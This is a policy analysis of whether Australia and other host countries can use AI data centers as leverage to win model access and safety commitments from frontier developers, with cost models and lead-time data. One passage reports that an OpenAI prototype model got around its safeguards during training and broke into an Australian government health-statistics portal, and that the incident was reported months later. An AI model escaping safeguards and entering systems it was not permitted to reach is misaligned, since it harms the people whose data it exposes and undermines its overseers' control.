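Egan suggests that a contract could impose a large fine on a developer that fails to give Australians access. It could also make the developer's use of the site, or of its electricity, depend on providing that access. She says she hasn't worked out the details.

If such a contract had been in force when the US government issued its June order, the developer would have been legally barred from serving Australians, but would have lost the power for half of its training if it failed to serve them. It would have had a very strong reason to lobby the White House for an exemption. Walker sees a worse possibility, in which the White House tells the company not to worry and punishes Australia over something else, such as trade.

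Egan warns that if the Netherlands used its chip-making machines to extract concessions from the United States, a trade war would follow and the United States would probably win. She therefore wants Australia to avoid hard bargaining and become a valued partner. In her view, officials in Washington rarely think about Australia's place in AI, though they have no wish to exclude it. If an important American company trained its models in Australia, she argues, officials would think about the country more often, and the company would argue for its inclusion. Her precedent is Pine Gap, the joint base in central Australia that helps the United States gather intelligence.

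This gentler approach suits some of Egan's demands much better than others. A developer wants to sell to Australians, so it would readily lobby Washington to allow those sales, and it would lobby harder if it had a large site in Australia. It has no similar reason to want officials to read reports about its internal models. To get those reports, a host government would need to write a reporting duty into the contract while it could still withhold a permit, and then be willing to enforce it. The gentler approach could plausibly win access to models, but the safety demands seem to need the hard bargaining that Egan wants to avoid.

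Merchant goes further than Egan and rejects threats altogether. She argues that a supplier has leverage when what it offers is essential, hard to design around, and scarce. A country that isn't a US ally must also be able to threaten to withhold it. She calls such a threat incoherent for a close ally, because the Americans value the Australian site largely for its reliability. Her alternative is "cooperative leverage", the bargaining power that comes from being indispensable and trusted.

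Australia has a good claim to that trust. It belongs to Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group with the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, and the US government has certified Australia's export controls as comparable to American ones. Merchant thinks Canada is the only member of the group that could compete with Australia as a training host. Britain has expensive electricity and little land, and New Zealand can't generate enough power. She wants Australia to use this position to bargain with the US government, developers and cloud companies. It would offer the cloud companies planning approval and grid connections in return for guaranteed capacity and prices for sensitive work.

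That last proposal is closer to a threat than Merchant's language suggests, since a company that refused the terms would presumably find it harder to get approval. But it is a modest threat to a company that hasn't built anything yet, and it is much less likely to start a trade war than cutting off a working site.

Merchant's own evidence suggests that a country can get some of these things without hosting. Australia has one memorandum of understanding with a frontier developer, Anthropic, covering safety work, economic data and forecasts of infrastructure needs. Britain has memoranda with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Merchant considers them stronger because each commits the developer to putting AI to use within government. Yet she thinks Britain cannot support data centers on the scale that training needs. Britain may have done better than Australia because its market is larger,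 or because its AI Security Institute has about £66 million a year, while Australia's institute has A$7.5 million.

Even the British memoranda set no terms for ordinary customers and only partly secure AI for sensitive government work, so a training host might still be able to get more, though nobody has tried yet. Merchant thinks that none of Australia's assets, including its data centers, currently gives it the leverage it needs.

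### What Australia asked for in March 2026

Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for the digital economy, is more cautious about trading compute for access than Egan is. He told Walker in August that it was one way to make Australia less vulnerable, along with using models from several suppliers, running models whose weights are public, and building its own for particular purposes. Charlton thinks Australia is attractive enough to be "choosy and selective", up to a point, about the data centers it accepts. He declined to name a target in gigawatts.

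He also says that companies deciding where to put a $20 billion or $50 billion data center care most about stability. This is a problem for Egan's sanctions, because a site is less stable if a government can cut its power over a dispute with Washington. A developer would demand better terms or go to Canada.

The government had already published its terms in March, in *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers* (Australian Government, 2026). They apply to new and expanded data centers, apart from small ones, and cover five areas:

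- **National interest:** Operators should protect sensitive data, prepare for disruption and restrict physical and digital access to their sites.
- **Energy:** They should secure new clean generation or storage to offset their demand, and pay their share of the cost of the grid.
- **Water:** They should use as little as possible, avoid drinking water where they can, and report what they use.
- **Jobs:** They should train Australian workers and offer them safe, well-paid work.
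- **Research:** Large providers should offer computing to start-ups, researchers and nonprofits on favorable terms, and base engineers and researchers in Australia.

None of the five expectations concerns model safety. The security terms might make it harder to steal a model's weights from an Australian data center, but a developer could meet every expectation without testing a model or reporting an accident. The expectations also weren't binding. The federal government would simply not prioritize energy-intensive projects that fell short of them.

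| Possible demand | Egan | Merchant | March 2026 expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the newest models | Yes | Yes | No |
| Computing for local researchers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reports on incidents and internal models | Yes | No | No |
| Work with the AI Safety Institute on testing | Yes | Yes, on national security | No |
| Guaranteed inference for sensitive uses | No | Yes | No |
| New clean power | Yes | No | Yes |

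Charlton singles out the research expectation as important and little noticed. He wants to use Australia's strength in energy and land to build up its research and its own AI companies, because he expects the profits to be there. He estimates that of each dollar a customer spends on AI, roughly 5 to 10 cents goes to energy, less than 10 cents to the data center, and the largest share to the model. Building up these industries is a sensible aim for an economics minister, but it means that the government used its first request mainly for industrial policy.

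### From expectations to mandatory standards

In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that the government would write national AI standards into law, with a bill due in early 2027, as Information Age reported in *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. The March expectations would become part of those standards, according to w.media's *Australian Government to mandate national rules for AI data centres*. A new Office of AI in the prime minister's department is responsible for drafting the standards and "unlocking" AI training in Australia. State and territory leaders backed the plan on 26 August.

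Safety entered the discussion in September, when the department published a consultation paper, *Getting it right* (PM&C, 2026). It separates requirements for all large data centers, such as those on water and energy, from conditions for AI training. The part on training discusses security and safety along with local research and support for artists. *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (International Business Times, 2026) lists frontier model safety among the consultation's subjects. The consultation is the closest the government has come to Egan's idea of letting developers train in Australia in exchange for safety commitments.

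In the same month, Anthropic signed its first Australian lease. The site is a planned 2.16-gigawatt campus on farmland about 250 kilometers from Brisbane, according to Reuters' *Anthropic signe son premier accord concernant un centre de données en Australie*. An unnamed source told Reuters that Anthropic would use it for inference, not training. A developer moving inference abroad to keep training at home would do the same, but Australian copyright law may explain the choice just as well. In July, Anthropic had tied its investment to certainty on copyright, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* (2026).

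The lease also suggests that Egan distinguishes too sharply between training and inference. The full campus would have more capacity than all of Australia's data centers combined have today. Anthropic couldn't quickly find another 2 gigawatts, whether for training or inference. The deal still needed approval from Australia's foreign investment regulator, which gave the government a chance to set conditions.

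OpenAI's behavior is less encouraging for a host. In 2025 it agreed to take capacity at a Sydney data center. In June 2026 one of its prototype models got around its safeguards during training and broke into an Australian government portal for health statistics. OpenAI told the government in September, through a general inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). The Sydney deal evidently didn't make OpenAI quick to report an accident with an internal model. Egan could fairly reply that a host should therefore write a duty to report into the contract.

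On 10 November the government said it would go beyond data centers and make safety duties mandatory. Frontier developers would have to secure their models at every stage of development, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluations and report incidents quickly. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". Officials told Information Age that the AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*).

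The duties would apply to every frontier developer that wants to operate in Australia, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government hasn't defined "operate", set a threshold for which models are covered, or named a start date. But if selling to Australians counts as operating there, the plan is much closer to the EU's approach than to Egan's. Australia would require incident reports from companies with no Australian data centers, the kind of rule she expects to have no effect.

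An Australian parliamentary committee's final report treats data-center rules and model safety rules separately, according to Piper Alderman's summary, *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The committee recommends a new license for large data centers that would cover power, water and location, and it suggests considering whether big projects should set aside computing capacity for public uses. For model safety, it recommends that independent evaluators work inside frontier developers with employee-like access. Developers that train abroad could meet the same requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes.

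These recommendations aren't law, and the government hasn't yet published its bill. If Anthropic and OpenAI accept the safety duties, it will be hard to tell whether they did so to keep their Australian customers or to get their data centers approved. A frontier developer that sells in Australia but has no plans to build there would be a better test of whether Egan is right about the weakness of Australia's market.

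## The case that hosting gives little leverage

Egan thinks Australia would gain leverage by hosting half of one developer's training compute. About a year earlier, in *Datacenter Delusions* (2025), Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, had argued that leverage would require much more. He asked what it would take to become an "AI oil state", a country with influence abroad because it sells computing power, and concluded that almost no country was on course to become one.

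### The 5% test

A major oil power in the 2010s controlled around 5% of world production, and Leicht uses that share as a rough guide for compute. The threshold for leverage might be higher for compute, because its exporters have no equivalent of OPEC, the group through which oil exporters agree how much to pump. It might also be lower, because nobody can stockpile compute, so a cut in supply hurts immediately. He doesn't calculate the net effect, so the 5% figure is more an analogy than an estimate.

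A country that hosts enough data-center capacity could push up world prices by holding back supply, perhaps blaming repairs or an energy shortage. It could sell capacity at a high price to governments that had fallen behind. In a serious conflict between the United States and China, it could even change sides and take its American chips with it, though Leicht calls this strategic suicide in normal times.

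Most of the national plans he looked at aimed for the equivalent of 100,000 to 500,000 H100s within two years. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power.) He thought this was too little to affect the world market, and that most governments hadn't worked out what else they wanted the chips for. The Emirates were the possible exception. If their chip agreement with the United States went entirely to plan, they might have about 2 million H100-equivalents through 2026, perhaps 5 to 10% of world supply. He expected the EU's planned "gigafactories" (large AI data centers) and France's own projects to make up about 2% of world supply between them when they opened in early 2027.

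The Emirati forecast now looks far too high for 2026, though Leicht called it the best case and could hardly have anticipated a war with Iran. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) reports that the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were still due by the end of the year, and that everything beyond the site's first gigawatt is only planned. All the country's data centers together used about 3 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of roughly 340 megawatts. Even if all of that had gone to AI, it would have been only about 1% of the world's AI capacity.

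The European forecast is harder to check because it covered only some of Europe's projects. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, nobody had started building a gigafactory by June 2026, so the gigafactories are behind the forecast. But private companies have built a good deal. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project about Europe and AI, puts the continent's share at roughly 5%, including non-EU countries such as Norway and Britain.

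The same forecast has world AI capacity at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026, growing about 2.2-fold a year, and reaching about 370 gigawatts by 2031. That implies about 66 gigawatts at the end of 2026, which gives these shares:

| | Capacity | Share at end of 2026 | Share in 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first part | 0.2 GW | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| Stargate UAE, complete | 1 GW | 1.5%, if it were ready | 0.3% |
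| Whole planned Abu Dhabi campus | 5 GW | 7.6%, if it were ready | 1.4% |
| France, as forecast for 2031 | 7.8 GW | n/a | 2.1% |
| Europe | 2 GW in 2026, 21 GW in 2031 | 3% | 5.7% |

These shares are rough, since Europe's 3% doesn't fit well with the forecast's own figure of 5% for today, but they clearly show the effect of growth. The whole Abu Dhabi campus would pass Leicht's test if it were running now, but would fall well short in 2031. France, which has the most capacity in Europe, would have less than half of what it needs to pass. Europe as a whole would just pass, but only if all its governments acted together.

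Leicht's skepticism therefore holds up well as a claim about the world market, but it is much weaker against Egan's case, which depends on a host's share of one developer's compute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also think a host with a single-digit percentage of the world market could do real harm if it can credibly threaten to take that share offline.

Whether a host's threat to shut down data centers is credible depends partly on who owns the chips. By one estimate, a 100-megawatt site with recent Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, so closing a gigawatt of capacity for a month would cost almost $2 billion. IT equipment, mostly chips, makes up about 80% of the cost of building a data center. If an American company owns that equipment, it takes most of the loss, but if the host's own state-backed firm owns it, the loss falls on the host. A country that buys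 its own chips to be independent may thus weaken its threat to turn them off.

### What Leicht recommends now

Leicht has since become more favorable to hosting. In February 2026, he argued in *Import Imperatives* that countries other than the United States and China should buy the best AI from abroad, because they can't realistically build it. Sellers could then raise prices, reduce supply, or cut these countries off, so he thought the buyers would need to build leverage to get reliable contracts.

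By May he had a specific trade in mind. A host would offer cheap or guaranteed power, and the cloud company or developer would sign a contract guaranteeing access to its best models. If the company broke the contract, the host would cut the data center's power and the company would lose its investment. If the US government tried to restrict access, it would face angry American companies with money at stake.

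*Cut Off*, in which Leicht makes this case, also argues that a computing shortage greatly reduces the leverage a country gets from the size of its market. Software companies can serve another country at almost no cost, but every answer from an AI model uses chips that could have served someone else. A developer that left a country during a shortage could sell at least some of the freed capacity elsewhere, so it would lose less than its local revenue. The shortage also makes data centers harder to replace, so it should help hosts and hurt countries that have only customers.

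In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that runs a podcast on AI, Leicht estimated that a country that could get a gigawatt of data-center capacity running within one to two years could probably ask for the same access as the US commercial market. But he knew of no country that had such a deal. The Emirates "couldn't ask for much", because it was hard enough to persuade Washington to let them have the chips. A project in Norway had the beginnings of a deal, but OpenAI partly withdrew and Microsoft took it on.

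Leicht still doesn't suggest that a host could use the same trade to govern developers, for example by getting a model tested or a release delayed. Even the promise of equal access would be limited. Leicht pointed out that Anthropic wouldn't have broken such a promise when it withdrew Fable 5 in June, because Americans couldn't use the model either. For models that developers release only to selected organizations, he thinks a country's security standards would matter more than its data centers.

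### Whether the developer can move its work

Suppose a developer answers queries from 20 equal sites, each 90% busy. If one host makes an unwelcome demand, the developer can close that site and send its work to the other 19, which will then be about 95% busy, and customers may not notice. Moving work between regions is a familiar idea, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues mention as a way to relieve strained power grids. Norway's experience also shows that a host can lose a developer, and any leverage over it, while keeping the data center.

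However, the other sites may be full. If all 20 were full, losing one would reduce the developer's service by 5%. This is closer to the situation in May 2026, when, according to Leicht, Anthropic was so short of capacity that it sought deals to use other companies' data centers, including one belonging to its rival xAI.

New capacity is slow to arrive. The National reports that about 2,300 gigawatts of projects are waiting to connect to the American grid. Queues exaggerate the shortage because companies file speculative and duplicate requests. People in the industry told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that two-thirds of data-center power requests "vanish" when developers have to pay. But large transformers take more than two years on average to arrive in North America, and changing the queue won't shorten that wait. Leicht himself wrote in 2025 that the best asset of an AI oil state might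 be its ability to get chips running when richer countries had chips but nowhere to plug them in.

Training is also hard to move, as Egan argues. The mobility argument is therefore strong for a small inference site and weak for a training campus, or for any gigawatt site during a shortage. But the host's leverage weakens over time, because a developer that expects trouble can have a replacement site within a few years. The host may get a one-off concession in the meantime, such as a payment or a share of the computing power. A duty to test every future model is harder to sustain, because the developer would have to keep complying after it had found another site. To maintain its leverage, the host would have to keep offering the developer room to expand.

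### Imported chips and models

Richardson and colleagues found that American-designed chips were used in every AI project for which they could find chip information. No supplier outside the US could come close to replacing them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips.

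A host therefore needs the US government's permission to fill its data centers, and has to keep getting it, because operators replace their servers every three to six years. That permission can change quickly. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* notes that in 2025 the United States imposed a license requirement on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and later reversed its decision. If President Trump carries out his November threat against building abroad, American companies might be unable to use a foreign site even if the chips are available.

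The host also depends on the developer for the model. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a country doesn't control a model just because someone trained it there. Seizing a working copy wouldn't bring much lasting benefit either, since the copy would fall behind without the developer's updates. And even a country with many data centers would have lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, because Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time and so suspended both models for everyone.

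Some of these limits on the host's leverage matter less than they seem. A government that wants incident reports from OpenAI needs only a way to penalize refusal, not its own copy of OpenAI's model. If the US government refused licenses for new chips, the chips already installed would keep running, so the host could use its leverage over the existing site for years, though the site would slowly become outdated. And if OpenAI planned to use the new chips itself, the US government would hurt an American company by withholding them.

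The skeptics' strongest argument is that hosts depend on chips that need a US license, because this dependence applies when a host would otherwise have the most leverage. A government can demand the most before it approves a site, while the developer is waiting and has little invested. But at that stage Washington can stop the project by refusing the license, and the host has no running data center that it could threaten to shut down.

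### Who runs the data centers

The US government may also be able to reach a foreign data center through the company that runs it. To try to measure how often this is possible, Richardson and colleagues searched for data-center projects in 193 countries, using an AI search tool and checking its results by hand. They found 775 projects in 123 countries outside the United States, with a total investment of about $360 billion. The list runs to the third quarter of 2024 and includes both planned and finished projects.

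Richardson and colleagues counted a company as an operator if it ran the data center or provided its cloud services, but not if it only supplied money or hardware. They used investment as a stand-in for computing power because few projects disclosed their chips.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
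| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| From the host country (excluding China) | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run fairly few of the projects, but these are the expensive ones. They account for about 75% of the investment in projects whose operator Richardson and colleagues could identify. Any exact figure is doubtful because a large group of projects has no identified operator, and the list predates most of the giant projects of 2025 and 2026.

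They then added the data centers inside the United States, using an estimate that these held 54% of the world's computing capacity. On that basis, the US government could claim jurisdiction over about 76% of the world's capacity. Epoch AI's newer figures put 72% of AI compute in the United States and 18% outside both the United States and China. If American companies run 56% of that 18%, the share under US jurisdiction rises to about 82%.

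Richardson and colleagues separate jurisdiction from control because several governments can have a legal claim over the same data center. If the UAE ordered an American operator to cut off a developer and the US government ordered it to continue service, both might have a valid claim, and the operator would have to disobey one of them.

Skeptics can fairly conclude that a host can't count on the operator to obey it. But the US government can't count on this either, and Richardson and colleagues expect that it would have to negotiate its claims with the host. The host can send police to the data center and cut its power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that a company that has sunk money into a country is easier to regulate than one that serves the country from another continent.

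A host country still has leverage when the operator is American, but that leverage is probably cruder. The host can shut down a site with little help. To have a developer's training runs monitored and reported on, it needs the operator's staff to cooperate, perhaps against their own government's instructions.

### Retaliation by the United States

A host that cuts off an American developer may end up in a dispute with the American government. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht says that if allies tried to build their own frontier model, Washington could punish them with tariffs on unrelated goods, less intelligence sharing, or less help with European security. The same measures would work against data-center hosts, though he wasn't discussing hosts.

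He also thinks the Trump administration habitually links unrelated issues this way. His example is a US-British technology agreement that included data centers. In December 2025, the Americans brought food safety standards into the negotiations, and the agreement stalled. This shows that Washington is willing to link AI to other issues, though Britain hadn't cut anyone off.

A host could lose far more from American retaliation than it would gain from a developer's compliance. Suppose it values a developer's incident reports at $100 million a year, and American tariffs would cost it $5 billion a year. It should stop demanding the reports if it thinks the demand has more than a 2% chance of triggering those tariffs.

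Leicht's answer is to make the deal with the developer and let the developer ask Washington for an exemption. Tom Reed, who interviewed him, objected that developers would be powerless if the government really wanted to restrict a model. Leicht agreed that data centers wouldn't help much where the security concerns were serious, but he thought exemptions for trusted allies were fairly easy to get if someone in the discussions argued for them.

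Like Egan's gentler approach, this works better for securing access than for making safety demands. A company that doesn't want to hand over reports on its internal models could even lobby Washington against the host.

Market regulators risk retaliation just as hosts do, as Trump's threat over the EU's fine on Google showed. But the EU can spread the cost over a much larger economy than a small host can. The small host's safest course is to put a safety demand in the original contract, since the developer would find it awkward to complain to Washington about terms it had signed.

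## Whether hosting adds bargaining power to market size

Suppose a government demands something that would cost a frontier developer $1 billion, such as reports that expose its commercial secrets. A developer that cares only about money will agree if refusing would cost it more. Whether the threat of also losing the country's data centers changes its decision depends partly on how much it would lose by giving up the country's customers alone.

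### The cost of refusing

Call the cost of the demand *c*. Three other quantities determine the cost of refusing it:

- *M* is the profit the developer loses if the government closes the market to it.
- *H* is the profit it loses until it has replaced the data centers it used in that country.
- *O* is the overlap between those two losses. A developer that loses a country's customers no longer needs the machines that served them, so it can use those machines in place of some that it has lost.

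A developer that refuses a demand loses M + H − O, so it accepts any demand that costs less. If the government could close only its market, the developer would accept any demand costing less than M. Hosting therefore changes the developer's decision only when the cost of complying, c, is between M and M + H − O. The threat to close the market is enough when c is below M, and the developer refuses when c is above M + H − O, even if it expects to lose both its customers and its machines.

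Take again the invented developer with $60 billion of sales a year. Half of that is profit before fixed costs, meaning costs such as rent that it pays however many customers it serves. Each gigawatt of computing earns $5 billion of this profit a year, so the developer uses 6 gigawatts in all. It deals with three invented countries (amounts are in billions of dollars for one year):

| | Share of sales | Hosted capacity | M | H if replacement takes a year | H if it takes two months |
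|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large market | 20% | 0.3 GW | 6 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Middle-sized host | 2% | 3 GW | 0.6 | 15 | 2.5 |
| Small host | 0.2% | 1 GW | 0.06 | 5 | 0.83 |

In the large market, M and H overlap completely. When the developer loses a fifth of its customers, that frees 1.2 gigawatts, four times what it had in the country, so it can do without the local machines. In the small host, losing the customers frees only 0.012 gigawatts, which replaces almost none of the lost gigawatt.

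More generally, if the machines are interchangeable and replacing them takes the whole year, the overlap equals the smaller of the two losses. Refusing then costs the developer the larger of M and H, not their sum, even if the country has both a big market and big data centers.

Suppose each country demands something that costs the developer $1 billion a year. The next table gives the full cost of refusing over one year and over three. The developer incurs M every year but H only once, because afterwards it has replacement hosting.

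| Cost of refusing ($ billion) | Market closure only | With hosting, one year to replace | With hosting, two months to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One year (the demand costs 1)** | | | |
| Large market | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Middle-sized host | 0.6 | 15 | 3.0 |
| Small host | 0.06 | 5 | 0.88 |
| **Three years (the demand costs 3)** | | | |
| Large market | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Middle-sized host | 1.8 | 16.2 | 4.2 |
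| Small host | 0.18 | 5.1 | 1.0 |

The host with the large market gets what it wants in every case, with or without its data centers. The host with the middle-sized market would fail using market access alone, but it succeeds when it also uses its data centers as leverage, even if the developer can replace them in two months. The host with the small market succeeds only if its data centers are slow to replace.

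Slow replacement helps the small host only if the developer expects the demand to last less than about five years. If the developer expects it to last longer, it does better to refuse at once, lose $5 billion in the first year, and be free of the demand after that. The large market's leverage has no such time limit, because refusing costs the developer $6 billion each year and complying costs only $1 billion.

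The developer can also comply for a year while it builds a replacement and then refuse, but this works only if it would not have built that capacity anyway. If it already planned to build another gigawatt in Texas and has customers waiting for it, losing the small host's gigawatt still leaves it one gigawatt short.

A developer's growth also weakens a host's leverage, but only over demands that become more expensive as the developer's sales rise. A report on an accident costs about the same however large the developer is, while delaying a new model by a month costs three times as much once sales have tripled. M triples too, but H for a fixed site stays about the same. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A host that stops building could therefore lose its leverage over release dates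 within a few years but keep its leverage over reporting for much longer.

### Shortages and gluts

The tables assume the developer has exactly as many machines as it needs. If it had a spare gigawatt, the small host's H would be zero.

Market closure costs a developer less during a computing shortage, as Leicht argued, because the developer can sell the freed computing to someone else. Suppose new customers would bring in 80% as much profit as the old ones. The large market's M then falls from $6 billion to $1.2 billion. Its 0.3 gigawatts of data centers, which added nothing before, now raise the cost of refusing to $2.4 billion. Even the EU might gain some leverage from hosting if computing were that scarce.

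A shortage of data-center capacity favors states whose leverage comes from hosting, while ample capacity favors those whose leverage comes from their customers. Since either condition can change within a few years, a ranking of countries by leverage in 2026 may not be much of a guide to 2030.

The model also assumes that machines are interchangeable. As Egan points out, chips for training and inference are becoming different. Machines that answered European queries may therefore not fully replace a training cluster, in which case O is smaller than the model suggests and hosting adds more bargaining power. O is largest when a country's data laws brought the machines there, because the developer needs those machines only for that country's customers.

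### How long it takes to replace a gigawatt

The small host's success depends on whether replacement takes two months or a year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives rough lead times for an AI company that wants more computing:

| What the company does | Size of the investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rents chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buys chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
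| Builds a data center | About $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Builds a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |

A gigawatt of data-center capacity is bigger than anything in this table. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that it costs about $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Two months is therefore realistic for a small inference site, but for a gigawatt, someone else would need to have that much capacity sitting idle.

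Construction times suggest that even a year is optimistic. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an American data center takes 24 months from project approval to first operation. This is the average of about 18 months for a site that starts on its own gas turbines and 30 months for one that waits for a grid connection. It excludes the search for land and the early permits, and even a 100-megawatt site needs about another year after opening to reach full capacity.

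Some projects have been much faster. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that OpenAI had the first 147 megawatts at Abilene powered in 13 months, and that Amazon had nearly 500 megawatts running within 18 months at a site it built for Anthropic in Indiana. Colossus 2, built by Elon Musk's company xAI in Memphis, may be the fastest to reach a gigawatt. It was on course to do so in 12 months, according to Quartz (2026).

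These are unusual cases. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) cites an industry report that puts the average American wait for power at four years. SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip industry, warns that a data center can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery. The American company Colt took six years to open a 100-megawatt site in Mumbai.

A developer starting from nothing would probably need at least two years. The small host's H would then be about $10 billion, and the middle-sized host's about $30 billion. But large developers seldom start from nothing, since they usually have several sites under construction and some choice about which to finish first. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* mentions that OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene, and a withdrawal like that can leave a half-built site for another company to take over. One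 year is a reasonable middle guess for a well-prepared developer that needs one gigawatt, but it looks too short for the three gigawatts in the middle-sized host.

A developer that loses a data center can serve users in Brussels from Texas only if spare computing capacity is available in Texas. Computing can therefore be hard to replace even though the World Bank describes it as highly tradable across borders.

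### What a gigawatt is worth

The hypothetical $5 billion a year per gigawatt is probably too low as an average. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that computing hardware lasts four years and that the building, with its power and cooling equipment, lasts fifteen. Spread over those lifetimes, the $44 billion cost of a gigawatt comes to about $8.4 billion a year, so a gigawatt that earned only $5 billion a year would never pay for itself. At their rental prices, a gigawatt would earn roughly $24 billion in its first full year, though revenue falls quickly as newer chips arrive.

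One result is too sensitive to a gigawatt's annual earnings to rely on. If replacement takes two months, the small host fails to get the $1 billion it demands when a gigawatt earns $5 billion a year, but succeeds when a gigawatt earns more than about $5.7 billion. The other results hold even if the $5 billion figure is doubled.

An average can also overstate the loss, because a developer that has to give up a gigawatt will cut its least valuable work first. It might make free users wait longer or postpone some experiments, and keep serving the companies that pay the most. The loss of a training site is harder to price. The machines earn nothing until the model they are training goes on sale, and a delay of a few months might cost the developer very little or might let a rival take the market.

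The model also leaves out the cost of the lost site. A developer that owned a new one-gigawatt site would have to write off about $14 billion of buildings and electrical equipment, even if it could ship every chip to another country. If the host kept the chips, the developer would lose the full $44 billion. These sums are much larger than the small host's H, but they fall first on whoever owns the site, and most frontier developers rent. A developer with a long lease may still have to pay part of them.

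### Whether the government would carry out its threat

The analysis so far assumes that the developer believes every threat. If it instead thinks the government will act with probability *p*, it complies when c, the cost of complying, is less than *p* times the cost of refusing. With one year to replace the machines, a $1 billion demand succeeds if *p* is above about 17% in the large market, 7% in the middle-sized host and 20% in the small host.

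How likely the government is to act depends on what it would lose by acting. The large market's customers pay the developer $12 billion a year. If they had to switch to a rival model worth 10% less to them, they would lose about $1.2 billion a year, plus the trouble of switching. The government would inflict $5 of damage on the developer for each dollar its own people lost. That ratio is fairly favorable to the government, but it would be worse if no rival had a comparable model or if the US government retaliated.

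A host that closes a data center loses rent, taxes, wages and electricity sales. The small share of AI's value that goes to data centers worries Charlton, but it makes a host's threat more believable, because a country that earns little from a data center loses little by closing it. In the model, a gigawatt supports $10 billion of the developer's sales. If a fifth of that stayed in the host's economy, closing it for a year would cost the host $2 billion and the developer $5 billion.

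If the developer can replace the site in two months, closing it hurts the host more. The developer loses $0.83 billion, while the host loses $2 billion a year until another tenant moves in. A host that wanted only some incident reports would find this far too expensive, and the developer would know it. Closing the site after the developer refuses doesn't produce the reports, so it helps the host only if it makes this developer or others more likely to comply later.

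In a shortage, the host could find a new tenant quickly, since other developers are looking for powered buildings with chips already in them. Shortages therefore make the host's threat cheaper to carry out as well as more damaging, while a glut makes it more expensive and less damaging.

The host's main concern is probably other investors, who would also ask for better terms after a shutdown. Nobody has measured that penalty for data centers, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues' scenarios for the war with Iran offer a loose comparison. In them, insurers charge Emirati data centers 0.5% to 1% of their capital cost each year, or $220 million to $440 million on a $44 billion site. If investors demanded a similar premium for political risk, a country hoping to attract five more gigawatts, at $44 billion each, would have to offset $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion a year or lose some of the projects.

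Governments can get around this problem with smaller threats. A fine under the EU's AI Act costs a developer much less than exclusion, but it leaves Europeans with the product and raises money, so a developer has more reason to expect it. A host can delay the next permit. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a three-month delay reduces the value of a 100-megawatt American site by about $178 million. They say most costs grow in proportion to capacity, which implies a loss of roughly $1.8 billion for the same delay to a one-gigawatt expansion. A host could impose this delay without interrupting existing operations, and officials could attribute it to administrative processing.

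These differences in credibility mean that hosting can add bargaining power. Suppose the developer sees a 10% chance that the large market would shut it out and an 80% chance that it would close the local data centers. The expected loss is $0.6 billion from exclusion and $1.2 billion from the closures, so only the threat to the data centers is enough to win a $1 billion demand. The 0.3 gigawatts added nothing when both threats were certain, but they could determine whether the developer concedes when only the smaller threat is believable. The percentages are invented, and a government willing to cut off a data center might be willing to close its market too. Still, a state with a large market shouldn't dismiss its data centers just because the losses overlap.

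### Before and after construction

A developer that hasn't built anything yet has no machines to lose, so it would lose only the site's advantage over the next best one. Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimate of the Emirates' advantage over the United States, scaled up to a gigawatt, is about $3.5 billion over the life of the site. At their 6% discount rate, that equals roughly $420 million a year for twelve years. The small host could therefore get a developer to make a single payment of $1 billion before construction, but not to accept a duty that costs $1 billion every year.

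Once the site is running, refusing costs the developer $5 billion in the first year, or far more if it owns the building. The host is now in a much stronger position, even though the country and the company are the same.

The economist Raymond Vernon described this pattern in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) and called it the obsolescing bargain. A multinational company has more bargaining power at first because it can invest somewhere else, so the host offers it generous terms. Once the company has built a mine or an oil field, it can't move it, and the host can use the investment as leverage. The government raises taxes, adds conditions, and may eventually seize the property. This is especially likely if the project is more profitable than anyone expected, or if local firms have learned to run it themselves.

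The theory became well known because it seemed to explain a wave of nationalizations in the 1970s. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) reviews the case studies and concludes that the theory has held up poorly as a general rule. Companies often kept their bargaining power, and many governments stopped imposing conditions on foreign investors and began competing for them.

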